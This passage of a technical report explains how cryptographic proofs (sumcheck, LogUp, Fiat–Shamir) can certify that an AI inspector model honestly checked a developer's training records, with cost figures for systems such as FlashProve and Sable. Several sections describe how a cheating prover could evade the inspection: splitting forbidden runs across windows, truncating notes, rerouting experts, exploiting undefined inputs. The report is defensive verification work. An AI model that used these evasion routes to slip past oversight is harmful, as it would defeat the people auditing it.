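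A cheating prover can still pass by luck. The extra *xy* disappears if *x* or *y* is 0, which happens at about 2% of points. A false polynomial of this degree can also agree with the honest one at up to two of the 101 values of *t*, which adds at most another 2%. Real systems pick their random numbers from much larger fields, such as Sable's, which has about 2¹²⁴ elements. If each entry in the product is a sum of 5,120 terms, the check takes 13 rounds instead of one, because each round halves the number of terms. In Sable's field, the chance of error in those rounds is about 10⁻³⁶.

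Sumcheck saves a lot of work on large matrices. Qwen2.5-32B, the main model in Solberg's tests, has weight matrices with 5,120 rows and 27,648 columns. Multiplying the activations of 4,096 tokens by one of these matrices takes about 580 billion multiplications. Proving the product by sumcheck takes on the order of 160 million operations, plus the work of committing to the numbers.

According to *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, ZK-DeepSeek compresses the product differently, multiplying its entries by successive powers of a random number *z* and adding the results. With *z* = 2, the example gives 19 + 2 × 22 + 4 × 43 + 8 × 50 = 635. Combining the columns of *H* and the rows of *G* in the same way gives 13 × 17 + 18 × 23, which is also 635.

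In plain sumcheck, the polynomial reveals information about A's records, because the 70 and the 96 depend on the activations, which depend on the records. A zero-knowledge system such as FlashProve-Next hides these numbers by adding random masks. Sable has no masks, and its proofs reveal some intermediate values to the verifier. Solberg intends it for auditors who are allowed to see the input, so A could not use it in its present form for the inspection.

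### Rounding and lookup tables

Sumcheck handles additions and multiplications, but a network also rounds, takes roots and applies curved functions. Even rounding causes trouble in a finite field, because field division doesn't give the rounded quotient. For example, 50 divided by 8 rounds to 6, but in the field of integers modulo 101 the result is 82, because 8 × 82 = 656, which leaves a remainder of 50 when divided by 101.

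Instead, the prover supplies the answer as part of the witness and shows that it leaves an acceptable remainder. If *c* is the answer to 50 divided by 8, rounded to the nearest integer, then 50 + 4 − 8*c* must lie between 0 and 7. With *c* = 6 it is 6, which is allowed, but with *c* = 7 it is −2, which is 99 modulo 101 and out of range. However, *c* = 32 gives −202, which is 0 modulo 101, so a prover could pass this check while claiming that 50 divided by 8 is 32. The proof must therefore also show that *c* is small, in this case no more than 12.

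To show that a number lies in a range, the prover uses a *lookup argument*, which proves that every value in a long list appears in a fixed table. Sable and FlashProve-Next both use a method called LogUp. Suppose the table holds the numbers 0 to 7 and the prover's list is 6, 6, 3. The prover first commits to how often it used each table entry, and the verifier then picks a random number *Z*. The prover adds up 1/(*Z* − *a*) for each value *a* in the list. It also adds up, for each table entry *v*, that entry's count divided by (*Z* − *v*). With *Z* = 10, both sums are 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/7, which is 80 modulo 101. If the list contained a 9 in place of one 6, its sum would be 5, and the table would have no entry to supply the matching term 1/(*Z* − 9).

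LogUp can miss forbidden values when there are at least as many lookups as field elements, which is a problem for large models. In a field of 101 elements, for example, 101 copies of a forbidden value *a* contribute 101/(*Z* − *a*), which is 0, so the check misses them. Solberg's largest run, on a text of 16,384 tokens, needs about 700 billion lookups, far more than Sable's prime of 2.1 billion. Sable therefore splits the lookups into groups of at most about 1.1 billion and counts each group separately.

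A lookup table can also replace a function. Each row holds an input and its correct output, and a random multiplier merges the two into one number for the check. If the merged number appears in the table, the output is correct. Networks use smooth curves called *activation functions*, such as GELU and SiLU, between their matrix products. *NanoZK* replaces these functions with 65,536-row tables and reports average errors of 0.026% for GELU and 0.021% for SiLU.

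*Normalisation* keeps activations at a steady size by dividing each row by the square root of its mean square. ZK-DeepSeek proves the root with inequalities. For the row (3, 4), the mean square is 25/2, or 12 with remainder 1. The system adds 1 to the 12 to avoid dividing by zero, which gives 13. The prover then supplies the root rounded down, 3, and shows that 3² ≤ 13 < 4².

Sable instead looks up the inverse of the root in a table. It first multiplies or divides the sum of squares by a power of four so that the result fits into 16 bits. This scaling can easily leave a gap in the proof. If the sum is 130,050, multiplying it by 2¹⁴ gives a number 32,767 larger than Sable's prime. Modulo the prime, that number becomes 32,767, a valid table input but the wrong one. Solberg closed this gap by also checking that only small sums are scaled up.

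### Attention

Language models use *attention* to combine information from different places in a text. For each token, the model computes a score for every token up to that point. A function called *softmax* raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total of the results. This gives positive weights that add up to 1, which the model uses to take a weighted average of the information from those tokens.

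The scores and the weighted average are matrix products, so sumcheck can prove them. For softmax, Sable subtracts each score from the largest score in the row and looks up the corresponding exponential in a table. The prover must show that it used the true maximum, so it gives the position of the maximum and proves that the score there has the stated value. If any other score were larger, its difference would be negative, and the lookup would fail because the table has no rows for negative inputs. Sable replaces the division with another lookup, which gives the reciprocal of the sum of the exponentials.

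Every pair of tokens needs its own lookup, so the work grows roughly with the square of the text's length. At 16,384 tokens, Qwen2.5-32B has about 134 million pairs in each of its 2,560 attention heads (the parts that compute these weights), or about 340 billion in all. At that length, attention makes up about half of Sable's proving work. An inspector that reads long logs in one piece would therefore take a lot of computation to prove, and A and B might prefer one that reads them in sections.

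### Proving that the right experts ran

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router scores all the experts for each token, and the model runs only those with the highest scores. Qwen3-30B-A3B, another model in Solberg's tests, runs 8 of 128 experts in each mixture layer. If the proof did not cover the choice of experts, A could route an incriminating message to experts likely to miss its meaning.

Solberg proves the choice of experts with a threshold. Suppose four experts score 9, 4, 7 and 7, the model runs the two with the highest scores, and ties go to the expert with the lower number. The prover names the last expert to qualify, expert 3 with a score of 7, and gives each expert a flag of 1 or 0. Lookups force the flag to be 1 for any expert that scores above 7, or that scores exactly 7 and has a number no higher than 3. The flags are then 1, 0, 1, 0, which add up to 2 as required. They would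 add up to 3 if the prover named expert 4 instead, and to 1 if it named expert 1.

A similar comparison proves the choice of the next token. The prover shows that the chosen token's score is at least as high as every other token's, and strictly higher than the score of any token earlier in the vocabulary.

The proof must not reveal which experts ran. If some respond mainly to computer code and others to Chinese, B would learn something about A's files from the list of active experts. Hiding this list is difficult because the proof also has to open the weights of the experts that ran, and the position of the opening would reveal which ones they were.

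Song solves this in FlashProve-Next by making the location of each block of weights part of the witness. The prover evaluates all the blocks it needs at the same public point, so the point doesn't reveal which blocks they are. It then merges the claims into one by multiplying each by a random coefficient. A lookup argument shows that each coefficient was applied to the block at the hidden location. The number of slots for such claims is fixed in advance, so B sees the same number of checks whichever experts ran.

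### Replacing the verifier's questions with a hash

In the sumcheck example, the verifier chose the point (3, 5) and then *t* = 4, and the prover had to commit itself before each choice. If the prover had known in advance that *t* would be 4, it could have sent a false polynomial that has the correct value at 4. This form of the protocol requires B to stay online and ask questions throughout. Nobody else could rely on the result, because A and B might have agreed on the questions beforehand.

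With the *Fiat–Shamir transform*, B no longer has to send the questions. The prover computes each one by hashing everything it has sent so far. In the example, it would hash the public values and the commitments to obtain (3, 5), and then hash these together with the polynomial to obtain 4. If it changes the polynomial, the hash changes and so does the question. B later recomputes the same hashes and checks the answers. The hash must include every message, because the prover could change an omitted one after seeing the question. A Sable proof contains about a million such questions.

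A prover that works alone can also retry without limit, changing a harmless random number and hashing again to try to get easier questions. In the toy field, where a false product passes about 4% of the time, cheating would take around 25 attempts. In general, the chance of success is at most the number of attempts times the chance of error in each. Solberg calculates an error of 2⁻¹⁰³ for Sable, so even 2⁶⁴ hash computations would give a cheating prover at most about a 1 in 550 billion chance.

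Song bounds the error of every round separately in this calculation, because a low error in the protocol's opening stage gives no protection if a later stage is weak. A prover can keep one false opening move and use all its attempts on a later question, rather than starting again each time.

### How much precision the inspector needs

In September 2026, Yoon and colleagues tested whether using fewer bits reduces the computation needed for proofs and makes models worse. They describe their work as the first systematic study of quantisation for proofs of language models. They used nine models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen3-30B-A3B, and varied the precision of the weights, activations and lookup tables independently.

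Because proving every combination would have taken far too long, Yoon and colleagues simulated the effects of rounding in ordinary software and measured how much worse each model predicted text from Wikipedia and the web. They then ran selected settings through DeepProve, the system by Gailly and colleagues, to measure proving times. The simulation left some steps, including the attention scores, in floating point, so a complete integer version might lose somewhat more accuracy than they measured.

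Weights needed much less precision than activations. With 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by no more than about 20%. With 16-bit weights and 8-bit activations, it rose more than tenfold for most models. Activations needed at least 12 or 14 bits, depending on the model.

The lookup tables caused even larger losses. The next table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text divided by its value without lookup tables, so 1 means no loss.

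| Model | 12-bit tables | 16-bit tables | 16-bit tables, but 24-bit for normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.01 | 1.00 | not needed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,248 | 1,127 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5,255 | 1,497 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | over 10,000 | 32 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 148 | 131 | 1.00 |

Yoon and colleagues traced the damage to the inverse square root in normalisation. At one such point in Qwen2.5-7B, the inputs ranged from 0 to about 65,461. A 16-bit table has 65,536 evenly spaced rows, so neighbouring rows were almost 1 apart, and 66% of the inputs rounded to 0. A 24-bit table, which is 256 times as fine, solved the problem. *NanoZK* had found almost no loss with 16-bit tables, but the largest model in its accuracy tests had 1.1 billion parameters. A and B cannot assume that settings that work for a small inspector will work for a large one.

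Lower precision hardly reduced proving time. Yoon and colleagues measured these times, in seconds, for an input of 16 tokens:

| Model | 16-bit weights and activations | 8-bit weights | 8-bit activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 104 | 103 | 106 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 222 | 221 | 228 |
| GPT-2 Large | 526 | 525 | 546 |

This is because the proof contains almost the same number of operations and lookups either way, as long as the numbers fit into the field. Table size mattered only at the upper end. Enlarging two of GPT-2 Small's tables from 16 to 24 bits raised the time from 103 to 266 seconds, while shrinking them to 8 bits saved nothing. 24-bit tables therefore make sense only where the model needs them.

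The length of the input had a much greater effect. These times, also in seconds, are for 16-bit weights and activations:

| Model | 4 tokens | 8 tokens | 16 tokens | 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 73 | 87 | 104 | 126 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 158 | 183 | 225 | 275 |

These inputs are very short, but an inspector would have to read thousands of tokens at a time. The tests do not show how proving time scales to that length, where attention makes up a larger share of the computation.

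Sable gets acceptable results from 8-bit inputs to its matrix products, which seems to contradict the finding about activations. The results probably differ partly because Yoon and colleagues fixed one scale for each activation matrix in advance, whereas Sable computes a new scale for every row while the model runs. They avoided such scales because proving them takes extra computation, but Sable needs only a few additional checks per row. Sable also rotates the activations to spread out extreme values, and rescales the sum of squares so that it can use a 16-bit table for normalisation. A and B should therefore choose the whole quantisation method, not just the number of bits.

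### The integer version and the model normally served

Even careful quantisation leaves a model that differs from the original. Solberg compared the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B with the usual floating-point version on Wikipedia text and found that they gave the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. For FlashProve's version of Llama 4 Maverick, he cites disagreement at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text. If the inspector reasons in writing before it gives a verdict, one different token can change all the text that follows, including the verdict.

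Scores on standard tests fell much less. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored at most 1.6 percentage points below the originals, so most of the differing tokens did not change the answer.

Quantisation is more likely to change a model's answer when the gap between its best and second-best answers is small. Solberg found that quantisation shifted this gap by a similar amount in all three models he tested, but it changed more answers in the Qwen3 models because their gaps were smaller to begin with. An inspector will usually have a large gap on records that openly describe a forbidden training run. The gap will be smaller on ambiguous records, where the integer version may output "violation" when the original outputs "no violation".

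When a provider serves the floating-point model but proves the integer version, the two can disagree, and even an honest provider then has no proof for the answer it gave. Song considers this a more basic fault of such systems than the computation they require.

### What a failed proof gives away

A failed proof also leaks information about the hidden activations, because whether the two versions disagree depends on them. The simulator that defines zero knowledge does not have these activations, so it cannot determine when to fail. Song shows that even a very low failure rate breaks the guarantee. If about one response in a million fails for numerical reasons, somebody who sends a million requests has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure.

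Reporting the failure as a general outage would not help, because the hidden numbers would still determine when the outage occurred. Song therefore tries to rule out numerical failures by having FlashProve-Next check the floating-point computation itself within proven rounding limits.

B would ask for far fewer than a million verdicts, but it would learn more from each failure. Suppose A runs the floating-point inspector and gets "no violation", then finds that the integer version returns "violation". If A reports that it cannot prove the verdict, B learns that the inspector's output on those records was close to the threshold between the two verdicts. B also cannot tell whether the failure is honest, because A would have reason to blame rounding if the true verdict were "violation".

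### Making the integer version the inspector

A and B can avoid this mismatch by agreeing from the start that the integer version is the inspector. A then runs the integer model to get the verdict and proves that same computation, so the floating-point original isn't used. Solberg wrote software that runs Sable's integer model exactly, and its output matches a reference version token for token. This software may be slower than the usual kind at serving many customers at once, which could matter to a commercial provider, but A needs only a few verdicts.

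The two parties should compare the finished integer weights as well as the program that produced them. Sable's conversion program uses floating-point arithmetic, and Solberg notes that it can round a few weights differently on different hardware.

A and B must then repeat on the integer version any tests they ran on the original. The most important tests measure how often it misses violations and how often it raises false alarms, using records with known answers. The test set should include many borderline cases, since clear ones would reveal few of the differences between the two versions.

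The form of the answers needs testing too. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the integer version of Qwen3-32B opened 527 of 1,319 answers in a step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original. An inspector whose explanations become longer might reach the agreed length limit before it states a verdict.

The test records should also resemble A's real ones. Sable fixes many of its scales using 1,024 tokens of English technical text, and Yoon and colleagues used a few passages from Wikipedia. Job logs, source code and messages in other languages could produce activations outside the expected range.

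In Sable, the integer model has no defined result for some values outside their range, so no proof is possible in those cases. Solberg found no such case in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 sequences designed to cause trouble, but he warns that someone who knows the weights could search for one. A knows the weights and writes the records, and B cannot rerun the model to check whether a failure was genuine. The safest solution is to define a result for every input, for example by replacing any value outside its range with the nearest permitted one. Sable already does this at several points. A and B would have to extend it to the rest and then test the inspector again, because the added rules would be part of the model.

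## What proofs cost for large models

Once A and B choose an integer inspector, they need to know whether it is practical to use. One data-centre graphics processor (GPU) can now prove in about a minute that a model with 400 billion parameters produced a particular next word from roughly two pages of text. A's records would be much longer, so A would have to prove them piece by piece, which affects both the amount of computation and what the inspector can detect.

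### Five costs

| Cost | What it consists of | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| One-time setup | Committing to the weights and preparing the software | A |
| Proving time | Computing time for each proof | A |
| Memory | The most memory the prover needs at any moment | A |
| Proof size | Data that A sends and B stores | Both |
| Checking time | Computing time for each check | B |

The setup is the least burdensome step, because A does it only once per inspector. FlashProve's setup takes about 39 minutes. zkLLM took 986 seconds to commit to a model with 13 billion parameters, according to Solberg. Developers usually leave such one-time work out of their headline figures. Sable's first proof on a new machine took 1,530 seconds, compared with 92 for the second, because the software first had to compile its GPU routines.

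Memory is a hard limit because a slow prover can be left running overnight, but one that runs out of memory produces nothing. For Qwen2.5-32B, Sable needed 37 GiB of GPU memory to prove a text of 4,096 tokens and 72 GiB for 16,384 tokens. When Solberg tried a text of about 32,000 tokens, the prover ran out of memory on a 96 GB card.

Proof size depends largely on the type of commitment. zkLLM uses elliptic curves, which allow very short proofs. Anchuri and colleagues report that its proof for Llama-2-7B is 183 kB. FlashProve and Sable use only hash functions, and their proofs are more than a hundred times as large.

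*Recursion* can shrink a proof. The prover makes a second proof, which shows that the first would pass the check, and sends only the second. According to *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, ZK-DeepSeek uses recursion to keep its proofs at a constant size. Solberg has built one part of a recursive layer for Sable. He estimates that proving the hash computations in Sable's checking program would add about 6% to the proving time for 4,096 tokens. This estimate excludes the program's other arithmetic, which he has not yet converted.

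### Why published speeds are hard to compare

Developers usually report speed in tokens per second, but they count different tokens. In its main test, FlashProve processed 24 texts of 1,024 tokens each in about 223 seconds, or 110 tokens a second if every token in the texts counts. However, each proof checked only one output token, so the run checked one token about every nine seconds. In another test, the developers checked every token of the replies, at a rate that Sun gives as 39 tokens a second.

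Proving time also depends on how many texts are proved together and how long they are. Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove one text of 4,096 tokens but 253 seconds to prove four together, because the work on the weights was shared. A single text of 16,384 tokens took 398 seconds, because attention needs more work in a longer text.

Running times can vary widely even on identical hardware. *zkLLMPoT* reports that the same configuration ran up to 70 times slower when other users were active on the server.

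Some published figures are projections, and others lack details needed to interpret them. *NanoZK* projects about two minutes for GPT-2 on 12 GPU workers. Its developers measured full blocks only up to a width of 128, on ordinary processors, and then scaled the slowest part of the computation by a single factor. The smallest GPT-2 has a width of 768. zkGPT's 21.8 seconds for GPT-2 is a real measurement, but Solberg notes that its developers do not state how many tokens it covers. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* lists 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B on one processor core, from a preprint that describes no experimental setup.

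The next table should be read with these differences in mind. It includes VerInf, an earlier open-source system that also proved Llama 4 Maverick.

| System | Model | Hardware for proving | Proving rate | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-13B | One A100 GPU | 2.6 tokens/s | – | – |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-7B | – | 388 s for one inference | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
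| DeepProve | GPT-2 | One machine | 174 tokens/min | – | 1 to 3.7 s |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | One machine | 86 tokens/min | – | 1 to 3.7 s |
| DeepProve, distributed | – | Several machines | 1,855 tokens/min | – | – |
| *NanoZK* | GPT-2 | 12 GPU workers | About 2 min for the model (projected) | – | – |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | One DGX Spark | 1,000 tokens in 14.3 hours | 93.6 GB | 17.7 hours |
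| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 44 tokens/s | 141 MB | 19 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | One H100 GPU | 110 tokens/s | 18.78 MB | 17 s |

The rates for zkLLM and DeepProve illustrate the problem. Gailly and colleagues report that DeepProve is 20 to 60 times as fast as earlier systems, yet it looks hardly any faster than zkLLM, whose rate is 2.6 tokens a second (about 153 a minute) for a model far larger than GPT-2. In their view, zkLLM does not prove the whole inference.

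DeepProve saves work by taking the finished text and proving that each token was the right continuation of the tokens before it. A proof that instead followed the model as it generated each token would either grow with the square of the text's length or have to model the computer's memory. Splitting the work among several machines speeds up proving further and reduces the memory each one needs.

To make the systems more comparable, Solberg divides proving time by the number of parameters and by the number of tokens. For mixture-of-experts models, he counts only the parameters that each token uses. The results, in trillionths of a second, are 30.2 for zkLLM, 0.56 for FlashProve and 0.48 to 0.75 for Sable on Qwen2.5-32B. On this measure, proofs have become around fifty times faster since 2024, although newer GPUs account for part of the gain. Sable also lacks the zero knowledge that the other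 two provide.

### How FlashProve handles 400 billion parameters

FlashProve's developers tested it on one H100 with 24 processor cores, using their integer version of the 4-bit Llama 4 Maverick. Each request was a window of 1,024 tokens, and each proof showed that one token was the model's top choice to come next. The developers targeted 128-bit security.

The mixture-of-experts design saves the most work. FlashProve proves the computation of only the experts that ran, so the amount of work depends on the 17 billion parameters active for each token. Proving the matrix products for all 400 billion parameters would take roughly 24 times as much work.

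Solberg's results show that the saving can be much smaller. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about a tenth as many parameters per token as Qwen3-32B, but Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens took 85 seconds for it, compared with 122 for Qwen3-32B. The work of handling attention and committing to all the weights does not shrink with the number of active experts. Per active parameter and token, FlashProve needed between a sixth and an eleventh of Sable's time on Qwen3-30B-A3B, partly because its texts were shorter and attention was a small part of the work.

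FlashProve also streams the weights, keeping them in the host computer's memory and loading one section at a time onto the GPU. The weights take up about 232 GB, which would fill almost three 80 GB GPUs before any proving began. According to Pogorelec, the prover therefore needs only one GPU with 80 GB of memory, provided that the host computer has roughly 290 GB of its own.

Batching spreads the fixed work over several requests. One proof takes about 58 seconds, but a batch of 24 takes 223 seconds. If the time grows linearly with batch size, each batch has about 51 seconds of fixed work and each request adds about 7 seconds. Part of the fixed work is checking the weight commitment, which uses the same data for every request in a batch.

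By the same estimate, larger batches would add little speed, since even an unlimited batch would reach only about 143 tokens a second. Razzaq reports 123 tokens a second for a batch of 64, the largest that FlashProve accepts, but FlashProve's performance guide describes that setting as unreliable on 80 GB cards.

The developers plan for a server to answer at once and for separate hardware to repeat the computation and make the proof afterwards. A customer could therefore act on a tampered answer before the proof exposed it. The delay would hardly matter for an inspection, because B checks the proof before acting on the verdict.

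FlashProve has three limits that matter for A and B. Its context, the text the model can consider at once, is at most 1,024 tokens. Its standard check accepts only greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the highest-scoring token. It also normally checks only one output token. In Constantin's report, Anthropic calls the system "intermediate progress".

### The comparison with VerInf

VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove that Llama 4 Maverick had processed 1,000 tokens, according to 孙. That is about 51 seconds per token, roughly 900 times as long as FlashProve takes with a single request and 5,700 times as long as it takes in batches of 24. VerInf's proof was also about 5,000 times as large as FlashProve's. B would have needed 17.7 hours on 20 processor cores to check VerInf's proof, longer than it took to make.

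The two tests used different hardware and proved somewhat different tasks. VerInf ran on a DGX Spark, a desktop machine much slower than an H100. But an H100 is probably not hundreds of times faster, so most of the improvement must come from the proof system and its software. Claude, Anthropic's own model, helped optimise the techniques FlashProve uses.

At VerInf's speed, proving a million tokens of A's records would take more than a year and a half, and the proofs would fill about 94 terabytes. At FlashProve's speed, the same job would take an afternoon.

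### One million tokens of records

A million tokens is about 750,000 words of English. Suppose A splits records of this length into 1,024-token windows and proves them at FlashProve's published speed.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | 1,000,000 ÷ 1,024 | 977 |
| Proving time on one H100 | 41 batches × 223 s | 2.5 hours |
| Data sent to B | 977 × 18.78 MB | 18 GB |
| B's checking time | 977 × 17 s | 4.6 hours |

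The rental cost would be small. Solberg gives a public price of $2.50 an hour for an RTX PRO 6000 in November 2026. At that price, A would pay $6.25 for 2.5 hours. An H100 may cost more to rent, but even at $10 an hour the proofs would cost about $25.

B could cut the time for checking all 977 proofs from 4.6 hours to about 14 minutes by running 24 checks at once, one per processor thread, if the computer has enough memory. This is faster because FlashProve's checking program gains little from extra threads, taking 21 seconds per proof on one thread and 17 seconds on 24.

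These estimates leave out some of the work. The prompt stating the rule must appear in every window. If it takes 124 tokens, each window has room for 900 tokens of records, so A needs 1,112 proofs and about 2.9 hours. FlashProve also assumes that the verifier knows the input. A and B would need a version that hides the records and ties each window to A's commitment. This would require extra hashing inside the proof, but each window holds only a few kilobytes of text, so the added proving time would probably be small.

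A large developer's plans, messages and logs could easily total a billion tokens. The proofs would then take about 2,500 H100-hours to make and fill 18 terabytes. A company that trains large models could spare the GPU time, since 1,000 H100s would finish in two and a half hours. B would need about ten days to check the proofs, running 24 checks at a time, but could use more processors. At this scale, sending and storing the proofs may be harder than making them, and recursion would be worth its extra computation.

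### What an inspector can miss in short windows

An inspector that reads 1,024 tokens at a time cannot connect facts from different windows. Suppose one of A's plans describes a project called Heron to train a model twice the permitted size. A job log from three weeks later shows that a training run named Heron has started. The plan alone does not prove a violation, because A may have dropped the project, and the log does not give the model's size. An inspector would output "violation" if it read both together, but might pass both if it read them separately.

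The same problem arises when a rule limits a total. If A splits a forbidden run into ten jobs, each may look harmless in its own window. A conventional program could add up the jobs if the logs were in a standard form, but it could not identify which jobs belonged together from the engineers' messages.

Overlapping the windows helps only with passages that would otherwise be cut in two. If each window started 450 tokens after the one before, every short passage would appear whole in at least one window. This would double the number of proofs and raise the proving time to about 5.8 hours, but the Heron plan and the Heron log would still be in different windows. A and B should also agree on the order of the records in advance, because otherwise A could arrange them so that related messages fall in different windows.

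Alternatively, the inspector could write a short note on each window and then read the notes together, but the proof would have to cover every word of the notes. FlashProve can check whole replies, but Solberg points out that it then applies a looser test than greedy choice and accepts a truncated reply as complete. A could therefore cut off a note just before it mentioned Heron.

Longer windows would be a better solution. With Sable's 16,384-token windows, A would need only 62 to cover a million tokens. The proofs would take about seven hours on one RTX PRO 6000, but they would not be zero-knowledge. Attestable, a company that launched in August 2026, also uses 16,000-token windows, according to noze. The company describes its results, from a single H100, as alpha benchmarks. Even with 16,000 tokens, messages written months apart would not fall in the same window.

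Having more windows also makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose the inspector answers "violation" for one innocent window in a thousand. If a single "violation" counts against A, the chance of at least one false alarm in 977 windows is 62%. To keep this chance below 1%, the inspector could make at most about one such error per 100,000 windows. A and B therefore have to measure the error rate on windows of the size they will use.

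Separate verdicts would also give B more information than it should have. If every window passes, B learns no more than from a single overall "no violation". If some fail, B sees how many failed and roughly where they are in the records. A could prevent this with a further proof that combines the hidden verdicts and reveals only the overall result.

### Why one checked token can be enough

A yes-or-no verdict needs only one checked token. To choose the token after the window, the model runs all the tokens in the window through all of its layers. The proof covers this computation and shows that the chosen token had the highest score. A could not skip a paragraph or leave out a layer, because the proof would no longer match the claim.

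A and B would have to adjust the prompt and the verdict format so that the first token determines the verdict. For example, the prompt could end with a question the inspector must answer "yes" or "no". They should check that the tokenizer encodes each answer as one token, and treat any other token as no verdict. A one-token answer also prevents A from cutting the answer short.

The drawback is that the inspector cannot reason in writing before it answers. This would probably make it less accurate on ambiguous records, where A and B most need a good judge. Written reasoning would also have to share the 1,024 tokens with the records. If the inspector used 450 tokens to reason and the prompt took 124, only 450 would be left for A's text, and the number of proofs would double.

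Checking every word of that reasoning would hardly slow the prover down. FlashProve found no measurable difference in proving time when whole replies were checked, because one pass through the finished text already produces the scores for every position. A and B would still need a stricter check than FlashProve's. Like Sable's, it would have to prove that the inspector chose the highest-scoring word at every step and stopped where it should.

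### How large the overhead really is

FlashProve's developers compared its proving time with the running time of *vLLM*, a widely used program for serving language models. They ran an 8-bit version of Maverick on eight H100s and measured the GPU time for *prefill*, the stage in which a model reads its input. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load they tested. 孙 reports that some online commenters wondered who would pay so much.

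Nobody has settled whether this ratio would hold against a faster server. The ratio rises when the ordinary computation gets faster, even if the proof takes as long as before. The vLLM figures suggest the server could be faster. In the vLLM measurement that gives the 72-fold ratio to FlashProve's GPU time, each H100 read about 7,900 tokens a second. At two operations per token for each of the 17 billion active parameters, this is about 270 trillion operations a second, or 14% of an H100's theoretical maximum with 8-bit numbers. At the heaviest load, the share was about 18%. No real server reaches 100%, but one that reached 40% would raise the overhead to about 210 times.

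Some evidence suggests that tuning can make a large difference. NVIDIA reports that software changes made Maverick four times as fast as an earlier version on its Blackwell GPUs, which are newer than the H100. Part of this gain came from a small model that predicts several tokens ahead while the large one generates text. This speeds up generating text but not processing input, so the factor of four doesn't directly apply to FlashProve's comparison.

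Sable's overhead depends heavily on the baseline. Its proofs for Qwen2.5-32B take 41 to 50 times as long as Solberg's own serving software takes to do the same work. For a 4,096-token input, the factor is about 90 against SGLang, another widely used serving program, which runs an 8-bit version of the model. Both comparisons include the time to generate 16 tokens. SGLang processes the input in 0.46 seconds, so Sable's overhead factor would be about 200 if only that step counted, as in FlashProve's comparison.

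A slow baseline can also make a proof system look better than it is. Sable's overhead for Qwen3-30B-A3B at 4,096 tokens is only a factor of 17, mainly because Solberg's software takes 201 milliseconds to write each token with that model. The factor rises to 41 when the baseline is reading alone.

At FlashProve's measured overhead, a company that wanted to prove everything it serves would need at least 72 GPUs making proofs for every GPU that reads prompts. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes DeepProve and similar systems as early-stage infrastructure that cannot simply replace ordinary high-volume serving.

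For A, the absolute proving time matters more. Reading a million tokens without a proof would take about two minutes of GPU time, and a better server might do it in under a minute. A's proofs would take 2.5 hours either way.

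## Cheaper checks and what each gives up

At FlashProve's speed, A could prove the verdicts on a million tokens of records in an afternoon, but a billion tokens would take about 2,500 GPU-hours. Other checks save computing by making B trust somebody, by showing the records to somebody besides A, or by letting some errors through.

Researchers designed most of these checks to catch a commercial provider that cheats to save money. Such a provider saves little unless it cheats on a large share of its work, so checking a small random part will usually catch it. A, by contrast, wants to change one verdict, and it can run the whole inspector honestly except for the small part it must alter to do so.

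### Proving random blocks of a run

FlashProve-Next, which Song published in November 2026, proves only a random part of each run. The provider runs its model in ordinary floating point, so it avoids the mismatch between a served model and its integer version. The check has four steps:

1. While the model runs, the serving software records the inputs and outputs of every matrix product and attention step.

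2. The provider commits to this record.

3. A hash of the commitment and the response selects the blocks of computation to prove.

4. For each selected block, the proof recomputes the output from the recorded inputs and shows that the recorded output is within a rounding limit.

Each check starts from recorded values, so rounding errors do not build up from one block to the next. The weights, recorded values and selected positions stay hidden from the client.

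To see how many blocks the proof must cover, suppose that a fraction *s* of the computation is wrong. A random block is correct with probability 1 − *s*, so *k* random blocks are all correct with probability (1 − *s*)^*k*. The provider can also retry in private, changing a random salt to get a different selection. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts over the life of the service and wants the total chance of success to stay below 2⁻⁴⁰. Each attempt must therefore satisfy

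(1 − *s*)^*k* ≤ 2⁻⁴⁰ / 2⁶⁴ = 2⁻¹⁰⁴.

Taking logarithms gives *k* ≥ 72.09 / (−ln(1 − *s*)). If half the computation is wrong, each sample halves the chance of escaping detection, so 104 samples are enough. If a tenth is wrong, the divisor is 0.1054 and 685 samples are needed. Song's counts are slightly higher because he reserves half of the permitted error for other parts of the proof, which lowers the limit to 2⁻¹⁰⁵.

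| Fraction to catch, *s* | Samples from the formula | Song's samples per pool | Total for three pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 104 | 105 | 315 |
| 0.3 | 203 | 205 | 615 |
| 0.2 | 324 | 327 | 981 |
| 0.1 | 685 | 691 | 2,073 |

The three pools are processing the input, producing the output, and choosing the output tokens. With a single pool, a provider could process a long prompt with the committed model and then write the whole answer with a smaller one, because writing might account for only 5% of the computation. Proving time grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples, so catching cheating on a tenth of the work takes about 6.6 times as long as catching cheating on half of it.

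Song also had to decide which blocks count as wrong. A matrix multiplied by zeros gives zeros, so a cheater could skip half the layers, record zeros for them, and pass almost every check. In one test, this saved 38% of the computation, but only 0.01% of it counted as wrong. Song therefore also counts a step as wrong if one of the few steps before it was wrong, which raised the share to 99%.

FlashProve-Next catches coarse cheating well. In a test on Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the checking program accepted the honest proof and rejected all 13 attacks, which included altered weights, 4-bit weights, skipped layers and a shortened context.

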